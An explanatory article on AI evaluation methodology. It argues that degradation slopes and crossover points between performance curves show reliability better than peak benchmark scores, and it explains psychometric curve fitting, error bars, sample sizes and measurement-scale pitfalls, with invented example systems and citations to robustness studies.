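# Comparing degradation slopes rather than peak scores when judging AI reliability

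## What does a degradation curve show that a single score hides?

A degradation curve plots how well a system performs as its working conditions get worse. The system can be software, a machine or a group of people. Conditions can worsen through noise, unfamiliar material, longer tasks, shorter deadlines, false information or deliberate attack. Engineers and psychologists have drawn these curves for decades. AI developers, by contrast, usually run a model on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and publish the percentage of correct answers, which leaderboards use to rank models.

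A single score measures performance under one condition. A speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right in a quiet studio might get 80% right in a moving car and 30% on a factory floor, or it might get 93% and 90%. The studio score would be the same in both cases, so someone buying a recogniser for a factory needs the curve that shows how accuracy falls as conditions get worse.

### The terms, and two invented systems

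The *stress level*, x, is how bad the conditions are on a stated scale. For the speech recogniser, it could be the loudness of the background noise relative to the voice. For a programming assistant, it could be the number of hours a task would take a skilled person. The *peak score* is a system's performance at zero or minimal stress, which is what most leaderboards report. A system's *leaderboard rank* is its position when systems are ordered by peak score.

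The *degradation slope* is the amount of performance lost per unit of stress. Percentage points are an awkward unit for this, because a percentage cannot go above 100 or below 0 and so has to flatten near both ends. Odds behave better. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the *logit* is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −1.4 at 20%. It has no top or bottom, so it can fall in a straight line:

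logit p = α − βx

Here α is the logit of the peak score and β is the degradation slope. A larger β means a steeper fall, and every extra unit of stress multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β), whatever they were before. (Real test results are scattered, so α and β have to come from a fit, and the line does not always turn out straight.)

Now take two systems. System A has logit p = 3.0 − 0.8x and system B has logit p = 2.0 − 0.4x.

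| Stress level x | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 77% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 65% | 69% |
| 4 | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 50% |

A ranks above B on a leaderboard because it fails about 5% of clean tasks, while B fails about 12%. But each unit of stress lowers A's odds of success by 55% and B's by only 33%. Their log-odds are equal when 3.0 − 0.8x = 2.0 − 0.4x, or x = 2.5. This is the *crossover point*, the stress level at which two degradation curves meet and the better performer changes. At x = 4, B's success rate is 15 points higher than A's.

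A *threshold* is the stress level at which success falls to a chosen rate, usually 50%. The logit of 50% is zero, so the 50% threshold is α/β, which is 3.75 for A and 5 for B. The threshold depends on both the height and the slope of the curve, so a high threshold could mean that a system declines slowly or only that it started with a high success rate.

Adding one stressed test to the clean one may not reveal which system degrades faster. Suppose a tester runs both systems at x = 0 and x = 1 and calculates the *relative drop*, which is the loss divided by the clean score. A falls from 95.3% to 90.0% and B from 88.1% to 83.2%, a relative drop of 5.5% for both. The tester would report that the systems are equally robust, although A's slope is twice B's. At x = 4, the relative drop is 53% for A and 32% for B. The mild test misleads because A starts near the top of the scale, where even a big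 change in the odds barely moves the percentage. This flattening is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* is the same flattening near zero, or near the score that guessing would earn, and either effect can be mistaken for robustness.

Testing only at the worst conditions loses information too. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which tests forecasting models on faulty sensor readings, points out that two models with the same error under the most severe fault may have begun to deteriorate at different severities. Its scoring method therefore samples severities evenly from the whole range and divides the expected error under faults by the expected clean error, so a score of 2 means that faults double the expected error. This is fairer than using a single endpoint, but the result is still one number, and two curves that cross can have the same average.

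Some researchers report the slope itself. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for judging models that predict molecular binding, sorts test cases into four to eight bins by their distance from the training data and fits a line through the performance in each bin. It keeps the slope of that line separate from the correlation between distance and performance. The correlation indicates that performance declines with distance, but only the slope measures how fast. A model that falls from 90% to 88% in even steps has a correlation of −1, and so does one that falls evenly from 90% to 40%.

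### Three meanings of "reliable"

People call a system reliable when it is usually right, when it gives the same result every time, or when it holds up as conditions worsen. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and consistency separately for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps. They tested 15 models on the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. To measure consistency, meaning how reliably an agent gets the same result on the same task, they ran every task five times, calculated the success rate p̂ for each task, and averaged (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it solves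 half the time contributes 0.

To see what this adds, take two agents that are both 80% accurate. One always solves the same eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, and its consistency over many runs is 0.36. A manager can work around the consistent agent by giving the two hopeless tasks to a person. There is no such fix for the erratic one. (An agent that fails everything also has a perfect consistency of 1, so the measure is no guide to quality.)

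Consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose a good deal.

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it and capped the result at 1. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs, and reworded the instructions. Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording separated them. This is odd, since a broken tool sounds like the harder problem. However, the study tested only one rate of tool faults and one intensity of format changes. A near-perfect ratio could mean that a model is robust, or that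 the disturbance was too mild to show a difference, as with A and B at x = 1. Rabanser and colleagues describe these scores as ceiling effects. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a curve measured over a series of rising fault rates. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge, but it provides little evidence about slopes.

Even a leaderboard rank depends on how much stress the benchmark puts on the agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the ranking of agents varies with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the judge. A benchmark with a larger share of hard tasks in effect tests agents further along the curve, so two leaderboards can rank A and B differently and both be correct.

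### Graceful degradation

*Graceful degradation* is an old engineering term. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines it as getting only slowly or slightly worse when things go wrong, and gives brittleness as its opposite.

The phrase "gracefully degrading" was in use in computer engineering by May 1975, when B. R. Borgerson and R. F. Freitas published "A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems". A standby-sparing computer swaps a failed part for a spare, while a gracefully degrading one carries on with the parts it has left, perhaps more slowly. The second kind is harder to assess because a machine running at half speed still works, but not fully. Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, concluded that engineers must evaluate the performance and reliability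 of such machines together, and proposed a joint measure called performability. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* later set out to measure how well a whole system degrades under many combinations of failed components.

Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow published psychology's version of the curve in the same year, 1975, in a paper on what limits performance in mental tasks, which Smith (2003) summarises in *Course Handout*. They plotted performance against the resources a person gives a task, such as effort and memory. Below some minimum, nothing happens. At the minimum, performance jumps to a base level, then climbs as resources increase, possibly with a plateau on the way. Eventually extra resources stop helping because the available information limits performance. They called performance on the climb "resource-limited" and performance on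 the final flat stretch "data-limited".

This is a degradation curve when read from right to left. As somebody with plenty of resources loses them, performance at first stays the same, then declines gradually (graceful degradation), and finally collapses at the minimum (brittle failure). A slope measured on one stretch would therefore be a poor guide to the others, even for the same person on the same task.

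Psychologists found another example in brain damage, where performance tends to deteriorate gradually as more neurons in a region die. A conventional computer program, by contrast, stops as soon as it needs an instruction that no longer works. Computer models of the mind can fail in either way. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model* compares two versions of a simulation of how listeners recognise spoken words, only one of which feeds activity at the level of whole words back to the level of sounds. As noise increased, accuracy declined gradually with feedback but collapsed suddenly without it. The version with feedback still reproduced the effects that the original model was built to simulate, so those older tests would have revealed little of the difference.

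Designers sometimes make the shape of the curve a requirement. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, a paper on error-prone controls such as brain-computer interfaces, calls for interactions in which performance declines in proportion to input error, without "cliff-edge" failures.

### The claim and its strongest rival

This suggests that the crossover point between two systems is a better predictor than leaderboard rank of which will fail more often in use. Real conditions are seldom as clean as a benchmark. If most of the work arrives at stress levels between 3 and 5, a buyer who goes by rank will pick A and get more failures than B would have produced. The claim is useful only if the curves cross within the range of conditions found in use and the stress in the test resembles the stress in use. How often each condition comes up also matters.

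The rival view is that slope mostly doesn't matter, and that a system should be judged by how well it performs under the conditions where it is used. A system that declines steeply from a high peak may still do better in all of those conditions than one with a flat curve that is always poor.

Two more invented systems show how strong this objection is. System C has logit p = −1.0 − 0.05x. Its slope is far gentler than A's or B's, but it is useless because it succeeds only 27% of the time in clean conditions and 23% at x = 4. It overtakes A at about x = 5.3, where both succeed 22% of the time and are too unreliable to use. System D has logit p = 8.0 − 2.0x, a slope five times B's, and its success rate falls steeply around x = 4. Yet at x = 2.5, where A and B are both at 73%, D still succeeds 95% of the time, and it stays ahead of B until x = 3.75. Ranking the four by slope alone would put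 C first and D last.

So a slope should be reported together with the curve's height, and the crossover point at least reflects both. That resolves the case of C and D, but a harder form of the objection remains. Real curves may rarely cross, because whatever makes a model better at easy work also makes it better at hard work. The leaderboard order would then be right at nearly every level of difficulty, however steep the curves.

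*CUDABeaver* (2026) gives seven models faulty programs for Nvidia's graphics processors to repair, and counts a repair only if the repaired program reaches a set speed relative to a reference version. Raising the requirement from zero to 1.5 times the reference speed cut the models' scores by between 8.5 and 40 percentage points. The gap between the strongest and weakest models shrank from about 42 points to about 10.5, but the order of the models largely held, and GPT-5.4 came first at every setting. The gap shrank by about 31.5 points, which matches the difference between the largest and smallest losses. If the same model came last at both ends, these figures suggest that GPT-5.4 lost the most points of all seven models and still finished first.

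However, this result is weak evidence about how models handle noise, misleading information or attack, because the grading became harsher while the task stayed the same. The gap shrinking by three quarters is also not entirely reassuring. It could be a floor effect, with every model's score too low to fall much further, or the curves could cross somewhere beyond 1.5.

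## How is a degradation curve measured and fitted?

Psychologists who study perception play a person a tone at several volumes, record how often the person detects it, and fit an S-shaped curve, the *psychometric function*, to the results. A degradation curve is the same kind of curve in reverse, with performance falling as conditions get harder. Most of the technique also applies to AI systems, and it is open to the same mistakes.

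### Choosing the scale, the levels and the items

The tester first needs a scale on which a higher number means worse conditions. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, took 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and altered them in seven ways, such as misspelling words or adding padding, at five levels of severity each. The altered text did not always match the requested severity, so Golsefid used a similarity measure to check how much each problem had changed. A problem requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2. Without this correction, each point on the curve would mix problems of different severities.

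One of the seven alterations, making the problem unanswerable, has no scale. Its five "levels" are missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise. Golsefid acknowledges that these differ in kind, and a slope drawn through them would mean nothing. Contradictory instructions are an in-between case. They are sensibly ordered, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command, but nobody knows whether the steps are equal, and the slope depends on how the tester spaces them.

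Human difficulty labels can also be a poor measure of how hard questions are for AI. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarises its work on 22 language models, describes only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question-writers assigned to the science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and how hard those questions were for the models.

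The levels should range from near-perfect performance to near-chance. A straight line fits any two points exactly, whatever the true shape of the curve, and a curve with three unknowns needs at least three levels to fit. Using five or more levels leaves at least two extra points for checking that fit.

Every level should use the same underlying items, because otherwise the questions at the hard end of the scale may be harder to begin with. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), for instance, sorts agent tasks into four groups by duration, but the mix of subjects varies between groups, so a curve can rise where it ought to fall. This may be unavoidable with task length, because a ten-minute task can't just be extended to two hours. Noise and padding are easier, since the tester can add increasing amounts to the same item. The alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged, though, or flaws in the questions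 will be mistaken for model failures. Golsefid used a language model to check that most of the altered problems still implied the original.

AI models often answer the same question differently on different runs, which adds noise unrelated to stress. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second part. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and further runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

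Miller advises against reducing noise in the scores by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, unless the tester wants to study the model at a low temperature. Lowering it changes the system under test and can increase the variance in scores between questions. In one of Miller's examples, that variance triples.

### Guesses and lapses

The full psychometric function, written for rising stress, is

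p(x) = g + (1 − g − l)·σ(α − βx)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit back into a probability. The *guess rate*, g, is the success rate that remains when stress has wiped out all real ability. On a test with four options it is about 25%. The *lapse rate*, l, is the failure rate that remains when the task poses no difficulty at all. A person blinks or presses the wrong key, and an AI system might give the right answer in a format the grading program cannot read. If both rates are zero, the formula reduces to logit p = α − βx. Otherwise β describes the decline between a ceiling of 1 − l and a floor of g.

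Ignoring g makes the decline look too gentle. Suppose the hypothetical system A, with α = 3.0 and β = 0.8, takes a four-option test. Guessing raises its score from 27% to 45% at x = 5 and from 3% to 27% at x = 8. Without a correction for guessing, a straight line between the logits at x = 0 and x = 8 gives a slope of 0.53 instead of 0.8. Between x = 5 and x = 8, where the floor effect is strongest, the slope is only 0.26.

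Ignoring l can do even more damage, as Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed with an imaginary observer who chooses between two options at six signal strengths, with 50 trials at each. The observer gets everything right at the strongest signal until the very last trial, then blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. The score at that level drops from 100% to 98%. If the analyst fixes l at zero, the gradient at the curve's midpoint drops from 1.045 to 0.560. If l can vary, the gradient is 1.062, almost what it was before the blink. (For a logistic curve the midpoint gradient is β/4, so halving one halves the other.)

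This happens because the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, selects the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. The original curve had practically reached 100% at the strongest signal, so it gave an error there a probability of about 3 in a quadrillion. One such error outweighs nearly everything else in the data. Because the ceiling is fixed at 100%, only flattening the whole curve can make the error less improbable. In a degradation test, the equivalent lapse would occur at zero stress, and the flattened curve would make a system prone to lapses look robust.

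Wichmann and Hill then ran 672,000 simulations, varying the lapse rate, the number of trials and the placement of the levels. With l fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%. Adding trials shrank the error bars but did not reduce the bias. Letting l vary between 0 and 6% removed nearly all the bias once there were 480 trials or more. With 120 trials, the estimates were unreliable for some placements whether l was fixed or allowed to vary.

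The 6% cap suits attentive people in a laboratory. An AI agent could well fail more than 6% of trivially easy tasks, so a tester would have to set the cap from clean data. Wichmann and Hill treat lapses as a nuisance and accept that their method estimates l poorly. But l matters in its own right to someone judging reliability, because it is the share of failures that no improvement in conditions will remove. Measuring it properly requires many easy items.

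Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, warn that analysts often set g and l to default values without checking them, which can bias the number they care about. But estimating everything at once has a drawback too. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these functions, shows curves with different thresholds, slopes and lapse rates that fit the same data about equally well. More testing near the ceiling and the floor helps to tell them apart.

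### Checking the fit

A fitted slope is of little use if the curve has the wrong shape. One way to check the shape is to leave out a whole stress level, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the success rate at the missing level. Holding out a fifth of the items is also useful, but it tests the shape less well because the remaining items still cover every level.

Wichmann and Hill also recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted curve and measuring how far their points scatter around it. If the real points lie much further from the curve than the simulated ones, the curve has the wrong shape, the trials influenced one another, or the observer changed during the test through learning or fatigue. If the real points lie much closer, someone may have removed those that fit poorly. If a system works well up to a point and then collapses, the fitted curve would probably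 fail these checks, and the analyst would need a more flexible one, such as a spline.

### Testing whether two slopes differ

To compare two systems, the analyst fits both at once. Let S be 0 for system A and 1 for system B. Then, leaving out guesses and lapses for the moment,

logit p = α + aS − (β + δS)x + uᵢ + vᵢx + wⱼ + zⱼx

Here a is the difference in height at zero stress and δ is the difference in slope, which statisticians call the *interaction* between system and stress. If δ is not zero, one system degrades faster than the other. For the invented systems A and B, whose slopes are 0.8 and 0.4, δ is −0.4.

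The last four terms are *random effects*. The term uᵢ represents how much easier or harder item i is than average, and vᵢ represents how much more or less stress affects performance on it. If people take the test, wⱼ and zⱼ are the corresponding terms for person j. The analysis estimates how widely these effects vary across items and people, so that its error bars apply to new items and new people. Ten runs of one AI model cannot replace ten people, because they show only how that model varies from run to run.

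Ordinary regression, which leaves out the random effects, treats variation within one person as if it were variation between people, so its standard errors are invalid (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions*). One of the paper's data sets comes from nine volunteers who judged by touch which of two surfaces moved faster. Each volunteer made 40 judgements at each of seven speeds, both with and without a distracting vibration, for a total of 560. The analysis gives each volunteer a separate slope and estimates how much those slopes vary around a common average.

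Fitting each person or system separately and then comparing the fitted slopes treats each slope as a single exact observation, even though a slope fitted from 100 trials is uncertain. *Integration of auditory and tactile inputs to localize haptic stimuli* avoids this problem by fitting one model to the raw answers.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. Its first analysis included a random effect for subject but none for the individual question (the item term), and the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points. Adding the item term reduced it to 1.30. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before a correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterward. Ranking six systems by slope also involves 15 pairwise comparisons,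 each of which could produce a false positive.

Random effects also change what the slope means. Suppose every item has a slope of 0.8, but half the items have α = 1 and half have α = 5. The average success rate falls from 86% at x = 0 to 39% at x = 5, a slope of only 0.46 in logits. The averaged curve is flatter than the individual curves because the hard items fail at lower values of x than the easy ones. Both slopes are correct, but an analyst should not compare one system's per-item slope with another's averaged slope.

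### Putting error bars on a slope

Miller considers simple formulas good enough for the error bar on an average score and reserves the *bootstrap* for more complicated quantities. A fitted slope is one of those. To bootstrap it, the analyst randomly draws as many items as the test contains, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits both curves, records δ, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded values. Wichmann and Hill devoted a companion paper to bootstrap intervals for thresholds and slopes.

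The bootstrap has to resample whole items, keeping each item's stressed versions, runs and answers from both systems together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule with rewordings of a question, because they are not independent of one another. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Miller found a larger gap on DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. If people take the test, the bootstrap has to resample them too.

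Intervals can also come from a *hierarchical Bayesian* analysis, which starts with a stated range of plausible values for each quantity, the prior, and updates it with the data to give a probability distribution for every slope and for δ. Estimates for systems or groups of items with few data also draw on data from the others, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The formula can include g and l as well. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this, built at the UK AI Security Institute with expensive agent tests in mind, where there may be fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It also compares rival formulas by estimating how well each would predict new data, which usefully supplements the checks on shape.

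Their rule for comparing two systems is less convincing. They call the systems equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. But a system with very few results has a wide interval, which could contain almost any other system's. It is safer to look at the distribution of δ and call two slopes equivalent only if nearly all of it lies within a margin chosen in advance.

The analyst also has to decide whether the interval describes accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the work behind the NIST summary, makes this distinction. Intervals for the wider population are larger, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider population. A buyer who wants to know how a system will degrade on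 next month's work needs the larger interval.

### How many items does it take?

Comparing how much two systems degrade takes more test items than most people expect. Suppose a tester measures both systems in clean and stressed conditions, with 100 independent items in each of the four cells, and success is near 80% throughout. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. A drop is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. The difference between the two systems' drops depends on all four scores, so its standard error is 4 × √4, or 8 points. Its 95% interval is ±1.96 × 8, or about ±16 points. If one system lost 10 points more than the other, the test would probably not detect the difference.

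Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of items. Narrowing the error bar on the difference from ±16 to ±4 points therefore takes about 1,540 items per cell, or more than 6,000 answers. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points would take more, about 3,140 items per cell, according to Miller's formula for planning tests.

Pairing, or using the same items in all four cells, greatly reduces the variance because a hard item lowers every score and much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. If ρ is the correlation between any two cells' results on the same item, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance of a difference between two scores, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5. If the same holds across all four cells,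 a margin of ±4 points requires about 770 items.

Repeated runs can reduce this further. Wang found that after pairing, the noise from run to run is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged runs. In the best case, where only run-to-run noise remains after pairing, five runs per item would reduce the 770 items to 154. In practice, some items will make one system fail under stress but not the other, and only adding more items can average out that variation.

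*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) shows how small a real study can be. It gave two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, for 160 attempts per model at each level. Gemini fell from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 88.8%. The curves appear to cross only because GPT-4o succeeded on one more attempt out of 160 at the last level. The two drops differ by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±8 points even if all 160 attempts were independent, which they cannot be with only 20 tasks.

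Spreading the items over more levels doesn't necessarily make the slope estimate more precise. With 100 independent items at each of six levels from x = 0 to x = 5, a tester would measure the slope difference of 0.4 between A and B to within about ±0.18. Splitting the same total of 1,200 answers between x = 0 and x = 4 would give about the same precision if the logit line is straight, but the tester needs the extra levels to check that it is.

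### Slope, threshold, area or a simple difference?

Ranking requires a single number, and the choice of number can determine which system comes first. These are the results for A and B, assuming perfect measurement.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation slope β | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% threshold | 3.75 | 5 |
| Average success from x = 0 to 4 | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| Average success from x = 0 to 5 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
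| Loss from x = 0 to 1 | 5.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Loss from x = 0 to 4 | 50 points | 28 points |

The slope ignores the curve's height, as systems C and D showed. *Beyond pass@1* describes a flat curve as the sign of a model that is safe to put into production, but it also describes a slope near zero as the sign of a model that is poor at everything. Either could be true, depending on the curve's height. Slopes also need clear units. Gupta gives one agent's slope as −0.50 for every 0.1 increase in the rate of tool faults, which would take it from a perfect score to zero at a rate of 0.2. The agent actually lost 10 points over that range, or 0.05 for every 0.1 increase.

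A threshold is easy to understand and act on, provided the tests reach far enough to find it. Gupta's models never fell below 88% under rewording, so any 50% threshold would be a guess. Golsefid uses a relative threshold, the "Collapse Point", which is the first level at which a model scores less than 80% of its own clean score. On whole-numbered levels, A and B both collapse at x = 3, so this measure cannot separate them. Because it uses the first level below the cutoff, a single chance dip can also trigger it.

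The area under the curve, which is the average success rate multiplied by the width of the range, uses all the data, so it is less sensitive to a bad result at one level. But it depends on where the tests end: A has the larger area if they end at x = 4, and B does if they end at x = 5. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cooperating robots and vehicles with faulty communications, reports the area alongside the whole curve and the ranking at every severity, so readers can see this kind of reversal.

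The clean score minus the stressed score is probably the most common summary, and it needs the fewest measurements. It uses only two points, so it cannot show the curve's shape. Scores of 95% at x = 0 and 45% at x = 4 could equally come from a steady decline like A's, with 65% success at x = 3, or from a system that stays at 95% until x = 3.5 and then drops sharply.

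## When is one decline really steeper than another?

Suppose the same change in conditions takes system E from 95% to 90% and system F from 60% to 50%. Which of them declines more steeply depends on how the tester measures the loss.

| Measure of the loss | E (95% to 90%) | F (60% to 50%) | Steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 | F |
| Relative drop | 5% | 17% | F |
| Growth in errors | 100% | 25% | E |
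| Logits | 0.75 | 0.41 | E |
| Arcsine scale | 0.096 | 0.101 | about equal |

The last row uses the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, an old statistical method for evening out the scatter in percentages. All five rows are correct. The degradation slope β is measured in logits, so ranking systems by β means choosing a scale on which E is steeper.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example of the problem. A driver with 100 km to go saves 30 minutes by speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes by speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h, even though both increases are 10 km/h.

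### Differences that another scale removes

Psychologists ran into this problem in research on forgetting. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds. In one condition, they recall less at 5 seconds and lose more percentage points by 20 seconds. Forgetting is a loss of stored information, but the experiment measures the percentage recalled, and nobody knows the curve that converts one into the other, so a larger drop in recall need not mean faster forgetting. Loftus drew four possible curves, on all of which more information means better recall. Under two of them, people forget faster in the condition with lower recall, under another they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the last they forget more slowly in the condition with lower recall.

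A *monotone* change of scale may stretch or squeeze the gaps between scores but keeps the scores in the same order. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction (a difference in slope) *removable* if some monotone change of scale would make the two declines equal. The difference between E and F is removable. F loses more points and E loses more logits, so some weighted average of the two scales must make their declines equal.

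When two curves cross, no monotone rescaling of the scores can make their declines parallel. The curves of the earlier systems A and B, for example, meet at x = 2.5. A scores higher at x = 0 and B scores higher at x = 4, and a monotone scale preserves both orderings. Parallel declines would require A's lead over B to be the same at every stress level, but on any such scale the lead is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 4.

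The same reasoning applies when stress helps one system and harms another. *RSPDBench* (2026), a test of image models on degraded satellite pictures, reports that a model called RAMEN scored steadily higher on two of the data sets as the pictures became coarser. If another model got worse on the same pictures, no change of scoring scale could make the two respond alike.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends Loftus's argument. A test of two systems at two stress levels yields three effects: the average gap between the systems, the average effect of stress, and the difference between the declines. The smallest effect is always open to this doubt, and for E and F the smallest effect is the difference between the declines.

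Much published research has the same weakness. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, a journal that publishes many studies of whether older people's performance drops more than younger people's when a task gets harder. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions they found, only four would clearly survive every monotone change of scale. They also showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and four recognised that the interaction could be removed by changing the scale.

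Researchers can sometimes establish a difference in slope without a crossover, and it helps to know roughly where the scale is stretched or compressed. One of Loftus's rules is that if the better system loses more percentage points, it also loses more on any scale that stretches the top end, as logits do above 50%. From x = 0 to x = 2, A, the better system, loses 15 points and B loses 11, so A's decline is steeper on all such scales. The rule doesn't apply to E and F, because the better system of that pair loses fewer points.

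Testing three systems at three stress levels allows another check, called *double cancellation*. Loftus gives nine invented scores that could belong to three systems. As stress rises, R scores 90%, 70% and 50%, Q scores 65%, 50% and 45%, and P scores 55%, 35% and 10%. The ranking never changes. Suppose the three declines were parallel on some scale, so that each system's lead over the next stayed constant.

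- R at medium stress (70%) beats Q at low stress (65%), so R's lead over Q outweighs the step from low to medium.
- Q at high stress (45%) beats P at medium stress (35%), so Q's lead over P outweighs the step from medium to high.
- R's lead over P would then outweigh both steps together, and R at high stress would beat P at low stress.

It doesn't: R scores 50% there and P scores 55%. The slopes therefore differ on every monotone scale, even though no two curves cross.

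Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest *matching*. To compare forgetting in old and young people, a researcher could give each person enough study time to recall half the list after an hour, and then lengthen the wait. Equal scores stay equal on any scale, so if the groups start level and one ends lower, that group really did decline more. An AI tester could do the same by giving E harder items until it also starts at 60%. But E and F would then be answering different questions, and stress may affect performance on them differently.

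So a crossover is firmer evidence than a difference in slopes, but it shows only which system does better on each side of the crossing, not how much better or why. Two curves that never cross may still have very different slopes. A crossover is also firmer evidence only if testers have measured both systems on both sides of it. An analyst who finds one by extending two fitted lines past the last tested level is assuming that the lines stay straight, and lines that are straight on one scale may be curved on another.

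### Which scale suits which decision?

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists. They point out that two declines may be parallel when measured in logits, but this does not make logits the true measure of what is happening inside a person. They do not object to saying that older people forget more words over a week, only to drawing conclusions about an underlying process from the number of words forgotten.

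This helps buyers, who mostly care about observable results. Neither Loftus nor the other researchers offer a rule for choosing a scale, but the buyer's decision usually suggests one. Suppose a company moves 1,000 jobs from clean to stressed conditions. If every failure costs the same, percentage points are the right measure, because the move adds 50 failures with E and 100 with F. If a repair team handles the failures, the proportional growth in failures matters more. E would double the team's work from 50 jobs to 100, while F would raise it from 400 to 500. If the company sells the finished jobs, the relative drop in success rate is the share of output it loses.

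Logits are more useful to a researcher who wants to predict success at an untested stress level, provided that the logit line fits the results at the tested levels. A buyer choosing between E and F doesn't need to compare slopes, because E fails less often in both conditions.

### Ceilings, floors and clean scores

Ceiling and floor effects are extreme cases of the same problem. An agent that fails almost every task, short or long, can have a flat curve because its score has little room to fall.

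Curves also converge at the floor. Suppose E and F take a four-option test under stress so severe that both are guessing. E falls 70 points, from 95% to 25%, and F falls 35, from 60% to 25%. E loses more only because it started higher. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point about memory: everyone's recall approaches zero after a long enough wait, so a large initial difference has to shrink, whatever the rate of forgetting.

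Logits do not fully solve this. They must still be corrected for guessing, and near the ceiling they magnify chance errors. On a 200-item test, one error gives a score of 99.5% and two give 99%, a difference of 0.70 logits, which is almost as large as E's whole decline. Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn against using a condition that is far too easy or far too hard as evidence that two groups are equal, because a test has little power to detect a difference there.

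Many benchmark designers instead divide by the clean score. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of models that find objects in noisy pictures, reports one minus the relative drop and describes this measure as independent of absolute performance. But it also finds a roughly linear relationship between the measure and accuracy. Better models may really be more robust, or dividing may not have fully removed the effect of the clean score. The relationship alone can't show which explanation is right. In *RSPDBench*, models with higher clean scores tended to have larger relative drops when pictures became coarser, but smaller relative drops under a different defect.

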